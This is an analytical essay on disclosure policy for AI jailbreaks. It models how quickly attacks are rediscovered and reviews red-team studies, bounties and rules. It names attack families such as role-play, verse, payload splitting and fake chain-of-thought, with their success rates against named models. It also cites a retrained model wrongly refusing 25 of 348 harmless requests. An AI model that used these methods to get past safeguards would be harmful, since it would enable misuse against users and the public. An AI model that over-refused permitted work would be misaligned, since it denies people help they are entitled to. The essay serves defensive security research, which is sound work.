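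An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. Against any particular target, success depended on the gap between the two models. If a and t are the scores of the attacker and the target, the gap is

δ = ln[a / (1 − a)] − ln[t / (1 − t)]

and for a typical target, the odds of success follow

ln[ASR / (1 − ASR)] = 1.73δ − 0.79

where ASR is the attack success rate with up to 25 attempts per request. Two equally capable models have a gap of zero, which gives about 31%. An attacker that scores 80% on the test should succeed against a target that scores 60% about 71% of the time. With the scores reversed, it should succeed about 8% of the time.

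Safety training can make a model more robust than its capability predicts. Four early Llama models were much more robust than predicted, perhaps because they refused so readily.

Kurakin and colleagues' results show that a stronger attacker still makes a large difference in 2026. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, three successive Flash models succeeded in 24%, 23% and 27% of scenarios, while the much more capable Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 66%. Against Argon, the Flash models never succeeded within 150 attempts, while another copy of Argon succeeded in 13% of scenarios. Allowing 320 attempts raised Argon's success rate against itself to 34%. Wallace and colleagues likewise found that their attackers succeeded more often when they could query the target more.

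These studies show that stronger models are better at attacking, but not that they are better at inventing methods. Panfilov and colleagues gave all their attacker models human-written instructions and examples. The stronger models may also have learned more about jailbreaks in training.

Panfilov and colleagues doubt that automated attackers find every kind of method. They write that payload splitting, multi-turn attacks and past-tense rewording "do not emerge naturally from automated pipelines", though these methods work on many models once someone has found them. They offer this as background and don't test it. Anvil has since used payload splitting, possibly because researchers suggested it. If Panfilov and colleagues are right, publication adds most for these less obvious methods.

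### How long would a secret last?

A simple model shows how the rediscovery rate affects the choice between secrecy and publication. Suppose someone finds a new weakness. Let r be the chance that attackers who don't yet know about it discover it in a given month. If the developer needs T months to fix it, the expected number of months in which attackers can use it is

E(T) = Σ [1 − (1 − r)ᵐ], for m = 1 to T

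Each term is the chance that attackers have found the weakness by month m. The formula counts the month of discovery as a full month of access. If the finder publishes, attackers know about the weakness from the start, so they have T months of access.

We assume that a fix takes two months after a public or private report, but six months if the finder tells nobody, because the developer then has to find the weakness itself or remove it by luck in later training. For a private report at r = 0.20, the chance that attackers know is 0.20 in the first month and 1 − 0.80² = 0.36 in the second, so their expected access is 0.20 + 0.36 = 0.56 months.

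| Monthly rediscovery rate r | Kept secret | Published | Reported privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3.0 months | 2.0 months | 0.56 months |
| 0.02 | 0.41 months | 2.0 months | 0.06 months |
| 0.005 | 0.10 months | 2.0 months | 0.01 months |

Publication gives attackers less time than secrecy when r is above about 0.115, and more time when r is below that. Private reporting gives them the least time at every rate in the table, but this follows from the assumption that developers act as quickly on private reports as on public ones.

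A developer might ignore a private report, and the weakness would then last as long as if the finder had kept it secret. At r = 0.20, private reporting is better than publication only if the developer acts on at least 42% of reports. At r = 0.02, private reporting is better even if the developer never acts, because attackers are unlikely to find the weakness within six months.

The most important assumption is that a fix exists. If nobody can fix a weakness for a year, attackers can exploit it for all 12 months if it is published. If it is kept secret, they can exploit it for 8.3 months at r = 0.20 and 1.5 months at r = 0.02. Secrecy therefore helps most when a weakness is hard both to find and to fix, and much less when attackers will soon find it themselves.

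The model also does not account for how many attackers gain access. Publication makes a jailbreak available to everyone at once, whereas someone who rediscovers it may keep it private. At r = 0.20, publication loses its advantage if it gives access to more than about 1.5 times as many attackers as rediscovery would. The harm from each month of access also depends on how much the method adds to what attackers can already do, which is little if most of them already have one that works equally well.

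Finally, r is unlikely to stay constant. It should rise as stronger attackers become cheaper and more widely available, so a method that would stay secret for a year today may be rediscovered sooner in the future. It also differs between methods, since a new pretext is probably easier to rediscover than a new search algorithm.

### Rediscovery rates for software flaws

Governments face a similar decision when their agencies find a flaw in widely used software, so researchers have tried to measure how often someone else finds the same flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a research institute, studied a private collection of flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. After a year, others had found about 5.7% of them, according to CyberScoop. That is about 0.5% a month, the lowest rate in the table above. The average flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years.

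The rate wasn't constant even there. At a constant 5.7% a year, others would have found about 1.4% of the flaws in 90 days and 56% in 14 years, but the actual figures were 0.87% and 40%. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the collection was small and perhaps unusual, and that the study measured how often flaws became public, so it may have missed flaws that attackers found and kept quiet.

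Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found more rediscovery than RAND did. Of the more than 2,600 flaws in their dataset, two different parties had reported 12.7%, ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. These totals cover years of records, so they can't be used directly in the model as monthly rates. But for both products, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. This implies that someone else reports at least 6% of Chrome flaws and 13% of Android flaws within that month, many times RAND's rate.

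The two studies probably found different rediscovery rates because many people search Chrome and Android for flaws at the same time, with similar tools and the prospect of a reward. Popular AI models attract the same kind of attention, so the rediscovery rate for attacks on them may be closer to the higher figures. For example, the attack that imitates a target's own reasoning appeared in three places at about the same time. But one case is weak evidence about the average method, because nobody knows how many other methods had only one discoverer.

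Both studies also predate current AI attackers, which could raise the rediscovery rate considerably. A single model can run thousands of searches, and its copies may try the same ideas because they have the same training. This makes independent discovery harder to define. Herr and colleagues faced a small version of this problem because Google's automated testing program had created many duplicate reports. When they removed these and made other corrections, their rediscovery rate for Chrome fell by about three percentage points.

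### Where jailbreaks differ

A software flaw is usually a specific mistake in a specific program, and a patch can remove it. A family of jailbreaks usually keeps working after any one prompt is blocked, so the model's two-month fix is plausible for a prompt but optimistic for a family. A family is also much easier to rediscover than a particular prompt, so the rediscovery rate depends on which one the finder is trying to keep secret.

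Jailbreaks also transfer between models from different developers. If the finder tells only one developer, the others may stay vulnerable, but telling all of them makes a leak more likely. A developer can update a hosted model for everyone at once, which is easier than getting millions of people to install a patch. But it can't recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so there may be no fix for those.

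Another difference is how many weaknesses there are. In slides for *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), a joint presentation with Herr, Ablon gave two possible reasons for low rediscovery rates in software. Flaws may be hard to find, or there may be so many that two people rarely find the same one. In the second case, fixing one flaw gives only modest protection, because attackers can find another. If jailbreaks are also this numerous, as they may well be, a low rediscovery rate for one jailbreak wouldn't mean that the model was safe, and neither keeping that jailbreak secret nor disclosing it would make much difference.

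### Do published attacks help defenders?

Publishing an attack lets other developers test their models for the same weakness and train against it. Such training worked against the past-tense attack in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*. But ordinary refusal training hadn't covered even that simple rewording, so it is doubtful that training on published attacks protects much against new ones.

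The developers of R2D2, an older open-weight model, trained it to resist strings from Greedy Coordinate Gradient. Its results suggest that this training protects against some attacks. Zephyr shares R2D2's base model but didn't receive the training. Liu and colleagues list attack success rates for both models, shown here in per cent.

| Attack | Zephyr | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 65.8 | 14.2 |
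| Greedy Coordinate Gradient | 69.5 | 5.5 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 66.0 | 13.6 |
| PAIR | 58.8 | 48.0 |
| TAP | 66.5 | 60.8 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 96.3 | 83.4 |

R2D2 resisted the attack it was trained on and most of the human jailbreaks, which look very different. Part of this resistance must come from refusing harmful requests in general, since Zephyr answered most of them even without a jailbreak. The training helped much less against PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo, which use language models to adapt each attack to the target. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on more than 80% of the requests.

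Later studies suggest the same. *Claudini*'s best programs succeeded every time against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, although the agents had developed them on other models. However, existing methods had already reached 82% after tuning, so the defence wasn't strong. Kurakin and colleagues recount that in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), attackers that adapted to each of twelve defences raised success rates from nearly 0% to over 90%.

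Kurakin and colleagues also show that a good result on known attacks can be misleading. Less than 1% of the attacks carried over from a public contest worked on recent Gemini models. Yet a new attack worked in 34% of scenarios on Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model in their own test. Their test differed in asking for harmless actions that the user hadn't requested, and a model may resist harmful ones more strongly. The researchers had also turned off Gemini's additional defences. Even so, the gap is large enough that resistance to published attacks is poor evidence of resistance to new ones.

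Defenders may therefore gain more from a capable attacker than from a list of old attacks. *Claudini* argues that any new defence should at least withstand automated research of this kind. Developers can build such attackers themselves, which weakens the case for publishing complete prompts. But smaller companies and academic researchers may lack the money or access to do this, and secrecy makes it harder for them to test defences. Kurakin and colleagues found that they couldn't reproduce most adaptive attackers, because researchers had withheld the code or models for fear of misuse. The only one they could use as a baseline broke 2 of 80 scenarios, so a defence that withstood only this attacker would look much safer than it was.

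### Keeping attack texts out of training data

Developers could also try to limit uplift by removing jailbreak texts from their models' training data. Researchers could still publish papers and people could still read them, but a new model would have less information about attacks unless someone gave it the literature.

Judging by O'Brien and colleagues' results for biology, filtering training data would probably work best on specialised knowledge, such as the details of 33 attack algorithms, and less well on role-play and false pretexts. If Argon's results without a list of strategies reflect reasoning rather than recall, knowing such a list may make little difference to strong attackers.

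Opus found a published method online, which suggests that web search would undo much of the benefit of filtering. Developers would therefore also have to restrict search or monitor it for attempts to find such methods. Filtering would not remove the methods from open-weight models that are already available, and attackers could choose a model from a developer that doesn't filter. Filtering by one company would therefore reduce misuse of that company's models more than it would reduce attacks overall.

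The main objection is that a model may need to know about attacks to resist them. The defence against the past-tense attack depended on examples of that attack. A model that had never encountered a jailbreak might also be easier to fool, as models trained without toxic text sometimes were.

As a compromise, a developer could filter jailbreak texts out of the main model's data but use them to train a separate classifier that checks the model's inputs and outputs. A classifier can learn to recognise an attack without being able to write one. The main model would then depend heavily on the classifier, and anyone who ran an open-weight version could leave it out. A developer could also filter the pretraining data and add a few attack examples during safety training, which should help the model refuse. But those examples would restore some of the knowledge that the filter had removed, as they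 did for Tice and colleagues' models.

Filtering published attacks out of training data would also help testing. A model trained on these attacks can learn to refuse those particular prompts, so its score on them may overstate its safety. Gautam and colleagues cite this kind of contamination as a concern with existing jailbreak benchmarks. If developers kept the benchmark prompts out of training, the tests would stay informative for longer, and researchers could share them with less risk of making them useless.

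## What do red teams disclose now, and which rules fit the evidence?

Someone who finds a jailbreak can publish part of it and withhold the rest. For example, they can describe the idea but keep the prompts private or share them only with the developer. Many red teams now do something like this, though they differ in what they withhold.

### What five red teams published

Four of the five cases below involve work described in earlier sections. The other comes from *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), in which Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as verse and tried them on 25 models. Twenty hand-written poems succeeded 62% of the time on average.

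| Red team | Published | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| Hagendorff and colleagues | Success rates, types of persuasion and a possible defence | The attackers' system prompt, the 70 requests and the conversations, which researchers can ask for |
| *Claudini* | All the attack programs the agents found, with the code for testing them | None of the attacks |
| OpenAI, on GPT-Red | Results, the training method, a new class of attack and a sample | GPT-Red itself |
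| Anthropic, on Anvil | Comparisons with human testers and general descriptions of strategies | Apparently the jailbreaks themselves, since 智东西 describes only results and strategies |
| Bisconti and colleagues | The idea, success rates and a harmless sample poem | The 20 adversarial poems |

Verse was already a known jailbreak, included in the round-up from ChatGPT's release day. Bisconti and colleagues' new finding was how well it worked on recent models, and they published that. An attacker who read about a 62% success rate knew where to start, so publishing the figures may have helped attackers more than publishing the poems would have.

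A model can also write such poems. Bisconti and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 five of the withheld poems as examples of style and had it turn 1,200 requests from a public benchmark into verse. The resulting poems succeeded about 43% of the time. This suggests that withholding the poems gained little, but testing that would require measuring R1's success rate without the examples.

Queiroz (2025), in *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, objects that withholding the poems keeps other researchers from properly checking the result, especially as language models wrote most of the poems and judged the replies. He also points out that the study doesn't separate the effect of verse from that of unusual wording in general. The original paper gives the largest increase in success as 18-fold in its abstract but threefold in its introduction. Outsiders could look into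 such discrepancies more easily if they had the prompts and replies. The idea of using verse as a jailbreak still spread quickly. Queiroz's paper appeared about a month later and proposed extending it to Portuguese verse and experimental prose.

Hagendorff and colleagues had a better reason to withhold their system prompt, since an attacker given only a brief instruction apparently failed. They did publish a defence that adds a fixed safety instruction to every message the target receives. In a test with DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker and ten of the requests, only five of 900 attack messages got a top-scoring reply. Other developers can try this defence without seeing the attackers' prompt, but they would need a comparable attacker to test whether it still works when the attacker knows about it.

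*Claudini*, which released everything, argues that the attacks would be hard to misuse because they need a model's gradients, which only open-weight models provide. But the strings these attacks produce sometimes also work on closed models, which weakens that safeguard.

OpenAI says in its announcement that it keeps GPT-Red separate from its products so that malicious users can't get the model's abilities, but uses GPT-Red's attacks to train other models. The Next Web's article, *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026), reports that the company considers GPT-Red too dangerous to let anyone else near it, which is stronger than OpenAI's own wording.

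OpenAI's announcement includes a sample attack that worked on GPT-5.1 but not on GPT-5.6. It also describes the fake chain-of-thought attack, whose success rate had fallen from over 95% on GPT-5.1 to below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had therefore largely fixed its newest model before it described the attack, but other developers' models could still have been vulnerable. For the office vending machine, OpenAI reported the weaknesses and then published the attack's results while new safeguards were still being tested.

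Anthropic summarised the comparison with human testers in a paragraph of its Frontier Safety Roadmap in October 2026, then published a longer post about Anvil in November. It left some details out of the public roadmap, partly to avoid revealing its current protections to attackers. All full-time employees can read the complete version.

### Coordinated disclosure for AI

Coordinated disclosure comes from software security, where a fixed publication date gives the software's maker a reason not to ignore a private report. The CERT Coordination Center, a US organisation that handles such reports, normally publishes after 45 days. Google's Project Zero usually gives makers 90 days.

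Government testers already work with AI developers in a similar way. Anthropic gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which check for jailbreaks. The testers found a range of weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic used the findings to strengthen the classifiers, then described the collaboration publicly.

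UK AISI also develops its own attacks, and has published information on Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that requires only feedback on whether a system blocked each message. The institute believes this was the first automated attack to beat Constitutional Classifiers, which people had completely broken only once in more than 3,700 hours of attempts. It says it works with companies to prepare defences before real attackers use such methods. Deciding how much to disclose about a method like this is hard, because outside developers need to know that the threat exists, but a detailed account could help an attacker build the tool.

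Reporting to one company also isn't enough when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI and a shared centre that would pass each report to everyone affected. It also recommends that developers accept reports of many kinds of flaws and protect people who find them in good faith.

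A centre like this would be especially useful for new attack families, which are more likely than individual prompts to affect many models. It would also concentrate a lot of dangerous material in one place. Most recipients might need only a description of the family and a harmless test case, and the centre could send the working prompts only to developers whose models fail the test.

### Bug bounties, contests and safe harbours

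A bug bounty gives people outside the company a reason to report a jailbreak instead of selling or posting it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a defence whose prototype had withstood thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many forbidden questions. Anthropic then opened a version to the public. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part and four teams shared $55,000. One of them passed all eight levels of the challenge with a universal jailbreak.

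Human testers now struggle to beat the best defences. 智东西 reports that people in one of Anthropic's biosecurity bounties spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight questions. Anvil produced seriously harmful answers within 24 to 48 hours. In another test, human experts needed about 102,200 requests to find the first substantial leak of a model's hidden reasoning, while Anvil needed 435. Attackers with a system like Anvil may therefore often rediscover a weakness that people rarely find, so a bounty with few reports doesn't show that the weakness will stay secret.

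Many red teaming programmes restrict publication. OpenAI warns members of its red teaming network that projects are often subject to nondisclosure agreements or stay confidential indefinitely. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of ChatGPT's agent on biology questions, and its nondisclosure agreement with participants covered all their prompts, the agent's replies and their findings.

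There are good reasons to keep working biology jailbreaks confidential, but agreements this broad also hide information that wouldn't help attackers, such as how often two people independently submit the same jailbreak to a bounty programme. Herr and colleagues used similar records of duplicate reports to estimate rediscovery rates for software vulnerabilities. AI developers could publish the number of duplicates for each broad family of jailbreaks, and the time between reports, without revealing any prompts.

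Contests can be more open. The best known is the Arena, which the AI security company Gray Swan relaunched in October 2026 with a $300,000 competition in indirect prompt injection. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the prizes. The public Arena uses models with their safeguards on. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for AI companies, where vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements and the safeguards are sometimes off.

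The rules require a person to supervise each AI agent in the contest. Kahn reports that anyone who ignores an agent while it does something it shouldn't is barred from this and future competitions. The Arena's best early competitor was a Melbourne lawyer, but attacks on agents now take more technical skill, and fewer people are able and willing to make them. The relaunched site therefore has beginner challenges and training certificates. Teaching beginners known attack families only makes sense if attackers gain little from the same lessons, which is plausible for familiar families such as role-play.

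The HackAPrompt organisers released the attacks they collected, while the organisers of the 2026 prompt-injection contest gave each company the attacks on its own models. This helps those companies, but a model from a developer outside the contest could have the same weakness, and that developer might not learn enough to test for it.

People who test models without a contract or an invitation take a greater risk, because a developer's terms of use may forbid jailbreaking and the developer could close their accounts or take legal action. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks companies to promise not to sue over good-faith research and to give such researchers a way to keep their accounts. Without these protections, a careful researcher may say nothing while someone anonymous posts the same jailbreak on a forum. A safe harbour helps even if developers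 want most prompts to stay private, because it makes private reports safer to send.

### What official bodies ask for

The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI sets an unusually specific limit on how long companies can delay publication by independent evaluators. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. For models that pose systemic risk, signatories promise to give some independent evaluators free access and not to retaliate against them for testing or publishing. The evaluators must follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. The company can ask for longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase a systemic risk.

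The code's limit of thirty business days, about six weeks, rests on the assumption that either developers can act quickly or the public interest in the finding outweighs the need to wait for a slower fix. This seems reasonable for a specific prompt, but six weeks may not be enough for a whole family of jailbreaks, and the exception could become the normal case. The protection also applies only to evaluators in this arrangement, so someone who finds a jailbreak while using a chatbot at home isn't covered.

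The US government's general policy on software flaws also favours disclosure. Anthropic quotes the government's view that responsible disclosure of a newly found flaw is in the national interest in the vast majority of cases. That policy wasn't written for jailbreaks, and it relies on a fix that removes the flaw. Neither the EU code nor the US policy covers how much of a jailbreak a finder should publish.

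In its roadmap, Anthropic promises a policy proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, covering their funding, access and independence. Such evaluators could check claims about withheld attacks, which would meet part of Queiroz's objection without making the prompts public.

### How severe is a jailbreak?

A disclosure rule also needs some agreement about severity, because a minor jailbreak doesn't justify a long delay. That agreement can be hard to reach. In June 2026, while Anthropic's models were offline during a conflict with the US government over export controls, experts disagreed about a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable. The model had refused to review some insecure code for security problems but agreed to repair it. Willison (2026) quotes an Atlantic article in which the security specialist Katie Moussouris said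 this was the model working as intended for cyberdefence.

After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic proposed a scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4, where each step up is several times more serious than the last. The rating combines four scores:

- capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- breadth: how many different attack tasks it works on
- ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the method into a working attack
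- discoverability: how easily an attacker can get the method

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets the lowest rating whatever its other scores. Assessors can raise the final rating, for example if there will be no fix soon, but they can't lower it.

Discoverability is close to the rediscovery rate. A method gets the full score if it is public or so easy to find that it might as well be. It gets zero if it takes months of specialist work to find, "and/or" if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. A simple role-play jailbreak that a researcher reports privately could get either score, because it is easy to find but confidential. The scale would be clearer if it rated how hard a method is to find separately from how many people know it.

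The scale also shouldn't decide what gets published. An easily found jailbreak is more severe and the developer should fix it quickly, but publishing it adds less danger because attackers could easily find it themselves. A jailbreak that takes months to find may get a lower rating and still be more worth keeping secret.

Anthropic already applies a similar idea to the software flaws Fable can find for users. It wants to let Fable find those that other widely available models can find, and to block it from finding the rest. The equivalent rule for jailbreaks would be to publish methods that widely available models already produce without help, and to be careful about publishing the rest.

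### What the three positions assume about reinvention

The case for open publication depends on a high rediscovery rate. If attackers will soon have a method anyway, secrecy mainly hurts defenders who don't know about it. Supporters can add that outsiders find mistakes in published work, which is a good reply to anyone who withholds a result but still asks others to believe it. The case is weaker when a method is hard to find and nobody can fix the flaw it exploits, because defenders who read about it may be unable to act on it.

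People who prefer withholding assume either that attackers are unlikely to reproduce the missing part, or that the possible harm is too great to accept even a small increase in risk. They can answer the objection about verification by sharing material on request, as Hagendorff and colleagues do. But then the researchers have to decide who gets access, and a student or a small company may find it harder to qualify than a well-known laboratory. Withholding also does little if a capable model can reconstruct the rest from the public part, as may have happened with the poems.

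Staged disclosure works best when rediscovery is slow enough for a delay of weeks to protect people. Supporters can tell advocates of openness that a short delay does defenders little harm, and tell advocates of withholding that permanent secrecy leaves other developers exposed. The main difficulty is that the approach depends on the developer fixing the problem during the delay. If the developer can't, the finder still has to choose between publication and secrecy when the delay ends.

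Each position is more convincing for some parts of a finding than for others. The idea of role-play is too widely known to keep secret, but a trained attacker like GPT-Red is expensive to reproduce. A finder can therefore follow different rules for different levels of detail.

### A rule for each level of detail

It makes little difference whether a model recalls or derives a method that is already public, because a malicious user can get it from the model either way, without a new publication. A model can recall a new method only if a description of it has already reached the model, so how often the method is rediscovered depends on whether models and people can work it out or find it by search.

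| Level of detail | How likely a capable model is to reproduce it unaided | Who needs it for defence | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family: the idea and why it works | Very likely for role-play, fictional framing and false pretexts; unknown for a new, less obvious idea | All developers, including small ones, and outside testers | Publish familiar families. Tell affected developers about a new one first, then publish after a short fixed delay. **Thin evidence on new families.** |
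| Statistics: how often each family works, and on which models | Impossible by reasoning alone, but an attacker with access to the models can measure them | Customers, governments and researchers comparing defences | Publish overall results. Delay detailed rankings of attacks on a current model until the developer has had time to respond. **Too thin for a firm rule.** |
| Working prompts | Very unlikely for the exact wording; fairly likely for an equivalent prompt, given a strong attacker and many attempts | The target's developer first, then other affected developers and researchers checking the result | Report privately and share with vetted researchers. Publish once the prompts no longer work on current models, except where they could help cause mass casualties. |
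| Trained attackers and tools | Very unlikely for a model trained like GPT-Red; more likely for an attack program, if the agent has published code to build on | Developers and academics who can't build their own | Keep the weights of trained attackers private, but let outsiders test defences against them under supervision. **Too thin for a rule on attack programs.** |

The rule for familiar families has the best support, because models use them without being given a list, and Gemini 4 Argon did about as well without prepared strategies as with them. The studies so far provide much less evidence about new families, which are the ones finders have to decide about. Payload splitting and encoding would once have counted as new. If models can't work out ideas like these by themselves, publishing the next one could help attackers a great deal. A fixed delay is a compromise that limits the damage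 whether or not they can.

It is hard to separate how much published success rates help attackers from how much the methods themselves do. Studies of uplift have usually given attackers strategies, code or experience, not success rates alone. An attacker with a limited number of attempts would probably benefit from knowing which known family of jailbreaks works best on a particular model. But customers and governments can't compare developers without numbers, and a developer that controlled publication could hide poor results. Publishing overall success rates would meet most of this need without telling attackers which method to try.

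Working prompts mainly help the developer whose model they break. To test its protection against leaks of hidden reasoning, Anthropic built a library of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a tactic that had worked before. 智东西 reports that the library cut evaluation time from about a day to three hours and still ranked the versions of the defence in the same order. As Anthropic improved the defence, the share of replayed attacks it missed fell from 31.5% to 0.4%.

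The success rate of extraction attempts in real traffic also fell, from 33.8% to zero on Fable 5.1 but only from 18.6% to 8.1% on Opus 5. Anthropic had made other improvements in the same period, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the library. The result for Opus 5 also suggests that a model can block nearly all replayed attacks and still have a real weakness. Outside developers would gain even less from the library, because its tactics were chosen for Anthropic's models.

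Defenders may not need other people's jailbreaks to improve ordinary refusals. Skye and Eam gave GPT-6.1 Sol a version of Gemma 4 12B whose refusals had been removed, and asked it to make the model safe again. Over 12 hours, the agent wrote its own training examples and used public test questions to measure its progress. On separate questions, harmful help fell from 470 of 663 judgments to one, compared with 26 for the official release. The retrained model also wrongly refused harmless requests in 25 of 348 judgments, while the official release did so in eight. Skye and Eam didn't test the retrained model against an adaptive attacker, so their results support sharing test questions but don't show that defenders can manage without examples of attacks.

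The last row of the table covers two kinds of attacker that call for different treatment. Reproducing GPT-Red would take a huge amount of computing, so keeping it private probably delays most attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from using it to test their own defences. Supervised access would help. For example, OpenAI could run GPT-Red against another developer's model and give that developer the successful attacks.

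Attack programs are harder to judge. In *Claudini*, two separate runs against OpenAI's safety filter produced very different programs with similar success rates, 75% and 80%, so keeping one of them secret would have achieved little. But both runs started from the same 33 published methods, and agents without that library did much worse on a related task. The library may be more important to protect than any single program, but most of it is already public. These results come from a few runs of one system, which isn't enough for a general rule.

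### Estimating the delay

A developer with an automated attacker can test how easily others might find a newly reported jailbreak. The developer can run the attacker many times against the same target, without describing the jailbreak or supplying starting strategies, and count the sessions in which the attacker finds it. Blind raters should decide which sessions qualify.

Suppose the developer runs 649 sessions, the number that Anvil ran in the test of reasoning leaks, and five of them find the method. The estimated chance per session is then p = 5/649, or about 0.8%. If attackers with a similar system run M sessions a month, the monthly rediscovery rate is

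r = 1 − (1 − p)ᴹ

With only 100 sessions a month, r would be about 54%. At that rate, the developer should assume that attackers will have the method soon, and delaying publication for a long time would protect few people.

A result of zero is much less informative. If none of N sessions finds the method, the highest plausible value of p at the 95% level satisfies (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05. If attackers run as many sessions in a month as the developer ran in its test, r could therefore be as high as 95%. To show that r is below 2%, the developer would have to run about 150 times as many sessions as attackers run in a month.

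The calculation assumes that sessions are independent and that attackers have a system as good as the developer's. Most attackers probably don't, since Anvil has special tools and works with its safeguards turned off, so the test may overestimate their chances. It could also underestimate them, because another model might try ideas that Claude never does. A developer could reduce this problem by running several models as attackers. Even so, the test is better at identifying methods that won't stay secret than at proving that a method will.
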